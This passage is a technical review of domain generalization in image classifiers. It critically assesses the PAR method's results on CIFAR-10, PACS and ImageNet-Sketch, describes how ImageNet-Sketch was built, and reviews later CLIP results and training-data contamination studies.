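The first experiment repeated the MNIST test from the HEX paper, with two surface patterns in training and a third at test time. Wang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs without the penalty and 50 with it, and set $\lambda$ to 1 as the most straightforward choice. PAR or one of its variants beat the plain network, HEX and two other methods in most cases, but the ranking of the variants was unstable. When the pattern helped predict the digit in training, PAR-M was the best method on original and low-frequency test images but close to the worst variant on randomly filtered ones. In a separate test of $\lambda$ values from 0.01 to 100, smaller values worked better than the one used for the main results, so those results did not depend on picking the best setting.

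For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 that classified about 92% of ordinary test images correctly, then tested it on images with altered color or texture. They applied the penalty after 250 epochs of training and kept it for another 150. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | HEX | PAR | PAR-M | PAR-B | PAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 87.7 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
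| Negative colors | 62.8 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| Randomly filtered | 43.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| Low frequencies only | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 61.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 62.9 |

Domain-adversarial training averaged 62.0%, even though it had access to unlabeled test images. Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that PAR's gains are small, and replied that accuracy on the altered images began to rise after the penalty started, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. This comparison within a single run is better evidence than the averages alone. The gains are uneven, though. PAR added 4.0 points on randomly filtered images but only 1.4 on low-frequency ones, which lack fine detail and so should have clearly favored a network that relied on larger structure. PAR-H, which targets larger patches, did worse than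 the plain network on all four kinds of altered images.

### How much local information did PAR remove?

Another reviewer wrote that the claim about discarding color and texture was "not well validated" and asked how accurate the side classifier was. The paper's appendix reports how often it identified CIFAR-10 images from single patches, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The penalty lowered its accuracy from about 20% to about 15% on ordinary test images, and from 12% to 10% on images with altered texture. On images with altered color, its accuracy rose from 5% to 8%. The 5% is below chance, which suggests that local color misled the classifier when colors were altered, and that PAR reduced this effect.

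PAR therefore removed about half of the side classifier's small advantage over guessing, but it did not force the network to discard local signals. After PAR, a network could still combine many weak local clues. If each of 101 independent patches indicated the correct one of two classes 55% of the time, a majority vote would be correct about 84% of the time, without using the arrangement of the patches. The real effect would be smaller because neighboring patches in a photograph are far from independent.

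Another weakness of the measurement is that it uses the same kind of classifier that the first layer was trained to defeat. A stronger classifier, trained from scratch on the finished features, might recover more. Later layers can also detect patterns larger than the 11-pixel patches that AlexNet's first layer processes, such as the local shapes in the tests by Burgert and colleagues.

### Results on PACS

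On PACS, Wang and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it with PAR for 100 epochs. The table gives percent accuracy on each test domain. MetaReg was the best earlier method that used the standard training setup, and it needs domain labels.

| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.3 | 63.1 | 87.7 | 54.0 | 67.0 |
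| MetaReg | 69.8 | 70.4 | 91.1 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| PAR | 66.9 | 67.1 | 88.6 | 62.6 | 71.3 |
| PAR-H | 66.3 | 68.3 | 89.6 | 64.1 | 72.1 |

As the theory predicts, the largest gain was on sketches, where HEX had gained only 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only domain without color. A network can still use local color when tested on the other domains, but not on sketches.

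The size of the gain is doubtful because the AlexNet row comes from an earlier paper, and plain AlexNet scores on PACS varied widely at the time. *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2019) lists five, with averages from 65.3% to 71.5%. The highest, obtained with extra changes to the training images, is above PAR's 71.3% in the standard setup. With the same changes, PAR averaged 73.1% and PAR-H 73.5%, which suggests a benefit of about 2 points instead of 4 or 5.

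The gains were even smaller in an independent test. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared PAR with a plain network twice, once in the setup of Wang and colleagues and once in their own. They list the results from the first setup beside the published scores for PAR-H, so that run probably used the PAR-H variant.

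| Comparison | Average, plain | Average, PAR | Sketches, plain | Sketches, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores, PAR-H | 67.0 | 72.1 | 54.0 | 64.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, Wang's setup | 70.2 | 71.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, own setup | 66.6 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 55.8 |

In their own setup, the half-point gain on sketches is far smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 4.7 points for the plain network). The text of the PAR paper gives the improvement over AlexNet as 2%, the difference between PAR-H's published 72.1% and the rerun baseline of 70.2%. HEX's published average is also 70.2%. The HEX paper used the same borrowed AlexNet scores, so much of its 3-point gain may also have come from a better-trained AlexNet.

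Xu and colleagues also found that changing the training images worked better than penalizing the network. Randomly varying brightness, contrast and saturation raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 62.4%, but lowered accuracy on photos by 2 points. Their method, RandConv, passes training images through small filters with random weights, which scrambles color and fine texture but roughly preserves larger shapes. One version reached 69.7% on sketches with almost no loss on photos.

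### Gains under equal tuning

Unequal baselines were a widespread problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare eight specialized algorithms with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimizes the average error. They used seven datasets and gave every algorithm 20 random settings for each test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

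No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average. On PACS, ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 85.7%, above the best published result of 84.5%. Domain-adversarial training, the method in the study most similar to PAR, reached 84.6%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's results to a larger network, careful tuning and training images that were varied in several ways, including random changes of color. They added that their result does not refute earlier work, since other methods might also improve with the same changes.

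They did not rerun HEX, which appears only in their list of published results, or PAR, which does not appear at all. The study therefore cannot show how either method would do under equal tuning, but the reruns of PAR by Xu and colleagues lend some support to its findings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm is incomplete until it comes with a way to choose its settings without test data. PAR lacks one. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 worked on MNIST but was too strong in later experiments, where it could damage accuracy within the first epochs. Wang and colleagues recommend lowering $\lambda$ or the learning rate when this happens, which protects training but does not identify the best value for an unfamiliar domain. They leave users to choose a variant based on their understanding of the problem. PAR-H was the best variant on PACS and the worst on CIFAR-10. Anyone who quotes its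 72.1% on PACS as the method's score is choosing the variant after seeing the test results.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that two later methods, Fish and Fishr, outperform ERM on all of DomainBed's harder datasets. Both methods encourage similar network updates across the training domains. But the comparison used images from the test domain to select models, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as valid benchmarking. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that test information can leak into the choice of settings even under DomainBed's standard rules.

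Evidence from 2026 still favors caution. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses its own matched run of ERM as the baseline instead of published scores, a control missing from the PACS tables for HEX and PAR. In a different field, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM overall and several were significantly worse in one of its two test settings.

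## ImageNet-Sketch: construction, first results and later use

PACS has only seven classes, too few to test whether a method works at the scale of ImageNet. Other sketch collections, such as Sketchy (125 classes) and Quick, Draw! (345), were larger but did not match ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-Sketch, which lets researchers train a network on ImageNet photographs and test it directly on drawings of the same classes.

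### Collecting the sketches

For each class, Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for black-and-white images using the query "sketch of" followed by the class name. They started with 100 images per class, then deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

ImageNet-Sketch uses new images from a separate search, whereas several other robustness tests alter the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Its results therefore do not depend on photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models.

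Copying makes the images less independent of one another. A network will usually get a drawing and its mirror image both right or both wrong, so the copies add little information. If a class had 25 different sketches and their mirror images, its score would be about as uncertain as a score from the 25 sketches alone. The developers describe the copying on GitHub but do not say how many copies there are.

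Searching by class name also causes problems when a name has two meanings. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch* has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The class "kite" is the bird of prey, but a search for sketches of kites probably returns mostly toys. The quality of such classes depends heavily on the cleaning, as does the quality of the 118 dog breeds, because a pencil drawing may not show whether a dog is a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier.

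Some of the images are not sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted 1,000 of them by style. They judged 937 to be renditions, their word for sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. Another 49 were "natural", meaning photographs or realistic renderings with fine texture, and 14 were ambiguous. Even a small share of natural images can matter when scores are low. If natural images made up 5% of the dataset and a network recognized half of them, they would add about 2.5 points to its accuracy, a fifth of AlexNet's original score. The researchers checked only style, not whether the class labels were correct.

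### First results

Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it for five more epochs on the same photographs with PAR. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch in percent. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's first five guesses.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.04 | 24.80 |
| HEX | 12.92 | 26.54 |
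| PAR | 13.06 | 26.27 |
| Domain-adversarial training, with unlabeled sketches | 13.60 | 27.12 |
| Jigsaw-puzzle training, extra augmentation | 14.69 | 28.98 |
| PAR, extra augmentation | 14.94 | 29.49 |
| PAR-M, extra augmentation | 15.01 | 29.57 |

PAR gained one point over AlexNet. HEX was almost level with PAR on top-1 accuracy and slightly ahead on top-5. Augmenting the training images (varying them, in this case partly by turning pieces of them gray) added 1.9 points to PAR's score, nearly twice PAR's gain over AlexNet. The comparison lacks two controls: an AlexNet trained for five more epochs without the penalty, and one trained with the extra augmentation alone. The extra epochs or the augmentation might account for part of the improvement.

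PAR's small net gain over AlexNet combines larger gains and losses. Both networks classified 5,025 images correctly. PAR was also right on 1,617 images that AlexNet got wrong, but it was wrong on 1,098 that AlexNet got right, which is 18% of AlexNet's correct answers. If the penalty made no difference, the 2,715 images that only one network got right should divide about evenly, with a standard deviation of 26. PAR's share was 260 above half, so chance in which sketches were included is unlikely to explain the gain. But the counts compare only one network of each kind, and another training run might have produced a different gain.

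These counts also help to settle how large the dataset is. The paper, like the developers' page on GitHub, gives a total of 50,000 images, 50 per class. TensorFlow, whose dataset catalog includes the released files, lists 50,889. The larger number gives

$$\frac{5025+1098}{50{,}889}=12.03\%, \qquad \frac{5025+1617}{50{,}889}=13.05\%$$

which are within 0.01 points of the published 12.04% and 13.06%. With 50,000 images, the results would be 12.25% and 13.28%. The 2019 experiments therefore almost certainly used all 50,889 images, and some classes have more than 50.

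### The stethoscope and the hook

A stethoscope is one of the images that only PAR classified correctly. Its confidence was 0.66, while the original AlexNet called the image a hook with a confidence of 0.39. Wang and colleagues conjecture that AlexNet focused on a curved part that resembles a hook. They offer similar explanations for AlexNet mistaking a tricycle for a safety pin and an Afghan hound for a mop. PAR also made errors. For example, it called three keyboards crossword puzzles, and two of those keyboards had missing keys.

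The explanations are plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues chose the examples because they were interesting, and did not, for instance, erase the curve to see whether AlexNet's prediction changed. A curve large enough to look like a hook may also extend well beyond the 11-pixel patches that PAR acts on in AlexNet's first layer. The hound's fur fits the theory better, since a small patch of it could look like a mop.

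### Changing the training images works better

Methods that alter the training images soon overtook PAR. Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet from scratch with RandConv, their random-filter method. It reached 18.09% accuracy, compared with 10.28% for their plain AlexNet, which was a weaker baseline than PAR's. An AlexNet trained on photographs repainted with the textures of paintings reached 17.62%.

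Xu and colleagues also measured how often their networks classified images by shape rather than texture in the cue-conflict test. The plain network used shape 25% of the time, compared with 48% for the RandConv version that scored 18.09% on sketches and 55% for a second version that scored 16.91%. Both versions did better than the plain network on both measures, but the one that used shape more often was less accurate on sketches.

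The highest score on the developers' GitHub leaderboard is 30.9%, from a ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained with texture-debiasing augmentation in 2020. This is more than twice PAR's score, but the two results come from different networks. The leaderboard has no plain ResNet-50 for comparison, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from the augmentation.

### A standard test for CLIP and its successors

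The use of ImageNet-Sketch changed with the arrival of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its list $v$ with the list $t_k$ for a sentence naming each class $k$, and chooses the class with the highest similarity:

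$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(v, t_k)$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labeled ImageNet examples. The wording of the sentence can reveal the image's domain, a hint that a network like AlexNet doesn't get. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on resistance to deliberately misleading images, uses "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet but "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch.

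ImageNet-Sketch is also a regular benchmark for test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its predictions using the unlabeled images it is classifying. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 23 such methods in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* Without adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 66.7% of ImageNet photographs and 46.1% of the sketches. OnZeta, which estimates how common each class is from earlier predictions, did best on the sketches, with 52.1%. Four methods lowered accuracy, including BCA, which scored 35.8% on sketches but raised accuracy by 8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The flipped copies in ImageNet-Sketch could favor methods that store earlier test images, because a stored sketch may reappear mirrored.

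Further training can produce gains of a similar size. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that more training on captioned images raised a pretrained CLIP model's score on ImageNet-Sketch from 44.2% to between 47.2% and 49.0%, depending on the training objective.

Much larger models score far higher. The table gives the zero-shot accuracies (%) reported in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which compares Meta's model of the same name with the strongest competing models.

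| Model | Training images (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 10 | 85.0 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 | 85.4 | 76.5 |
| BASIC | 6.6 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP2, small version | 10 | 78.2 | 68.9 |

CoCa's accuracy is only 9 points lower on sketches than on photographs. Model size does not fully explain accuracy on sketches, because the small SigLIP2 scores 23 points higher on them than the CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested, though both have the same kind of image network. The two models differ in their training data and other parts of their training.

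### Removing the closest matches

The networks that Wang and colleagues tested when they released ImageNet-Sketch had learned almost entirely from photographs. A model trained on data from the web has probably seen many drawings, possibly including some of those in ImageNet-Sketch. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) investigates this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP.

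They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart. Duplicates alone can explain little of the model's overall score, because a 34-point advantage on 3.1% of the images adds only about one point.

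The researchers therefore removed a much wider group of images. They measured similarity by comparing the number lists that CLIP produces for two pictures. For each test sketch $t$, they found its similarity $s(t)$ to the closest ImageNet training photograph, then deleted every LAION image $x$ for which

$$\cos(t,x) > s(t)$$

Filtering left no LAION images that were closer to any test sketch than ImageNet's own photographs were. It removed 8.3 million images from a training set of 201 million, which combined a de-duplicated half of LAION with the ImageNet photographs.

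A CLIP model trained on what remained scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs hardly changed, at 68.3%. Networks trained only on ImageNet that reach this accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success, but they acknowledged that many other drawings remained in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, they had removed similar sketches of dogs, but CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats.

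### Removing drawings as a whole

The 2024 study, by a largely overlapping team, tested whether those remaining drawings mattered. It examined domain contamination, which occurs when training data includes images in the style of a test set that was meant to be unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the texture was fine (natural) or simplified (rendition).

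They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images to sort the rest of the de-duplicated collection, about 200 million images. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted images in a separate labeled set were classified correctly. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out almost two-thirds of the collection. They applied the same filter to the test sets, and the cleaned version of ImageNet-Sketch has 34,564 images in 991 classes. Most of the images discarded from ImageNet-Sketch were probably genuine sketches that fell below the confidence threshold.

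The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The table gives average top-1 accuracy in percent on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
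| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The two middle rows show that replacing natural images with renditions alone produced the same improvement, so the many ambiguous images in the random sample are not needed to explain its advantage.

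These averages combine ImageNet-Sketch with ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and five sets of paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the separate ImageNet-Sketch results only as graphs, which show the same pattern. For a given accuracy on photographs, the model trained on natural images was much closer to ImageNet-trained networks than the model trained on renditions was.

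The study also helps explain the 2023 result, because even the most heavily pruned training set in that experiment was at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images. The two findings are compatible if CLIP needs many drawings in its training data but not close copies of the test sketches. The model can then combine what it has learned about drawings in general with what it has learned about each object, which is useful but is not generalization to an unfamiliar domain. A web-trained model's score of 77% on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a style absent from its training data.

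Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding photographs was less efficient than adding renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that larger collections of photographs alone will not stop networks from relying on texture.

### How far the result extends

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their 2024 result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss from removing renditions stayed about the same between 4 million and 57 million training images, the largest size they tested. That is reasonable evidence, but the extrapolation is long, since the models with the highest sketch scores were trained on about 80 to 180 times as many images. The experiments also did not control which objects appeared in each training set. If some classes are more common among LAION's drawings than among its photographs, part of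 the difference may come from the objects rather than the style.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP on 33 datasets at varying distances from ImageNet. After further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the more distant datasets, which the researchers consider consistent with domain contamination. They argue for more demanding tests of such models, and *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed for models trained on web-scale data. Huang and colleagues still include ImageNet-Sketch among the distribution shifts on which they test CLIP. Sketches are clearly harder for CLIP than photographs, but that does not show that they were absent from its training data.

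ImageNet-Sketch still tests networks trained only on ImageNet on a largely unfamiliar domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet and on a version filtered to keep only natural images, and found no significant difference in accuracy on any of the test sets. The 2019 scores for AlexNet, HEX and PAR therefore remain valid measures of performance outside the training domain.
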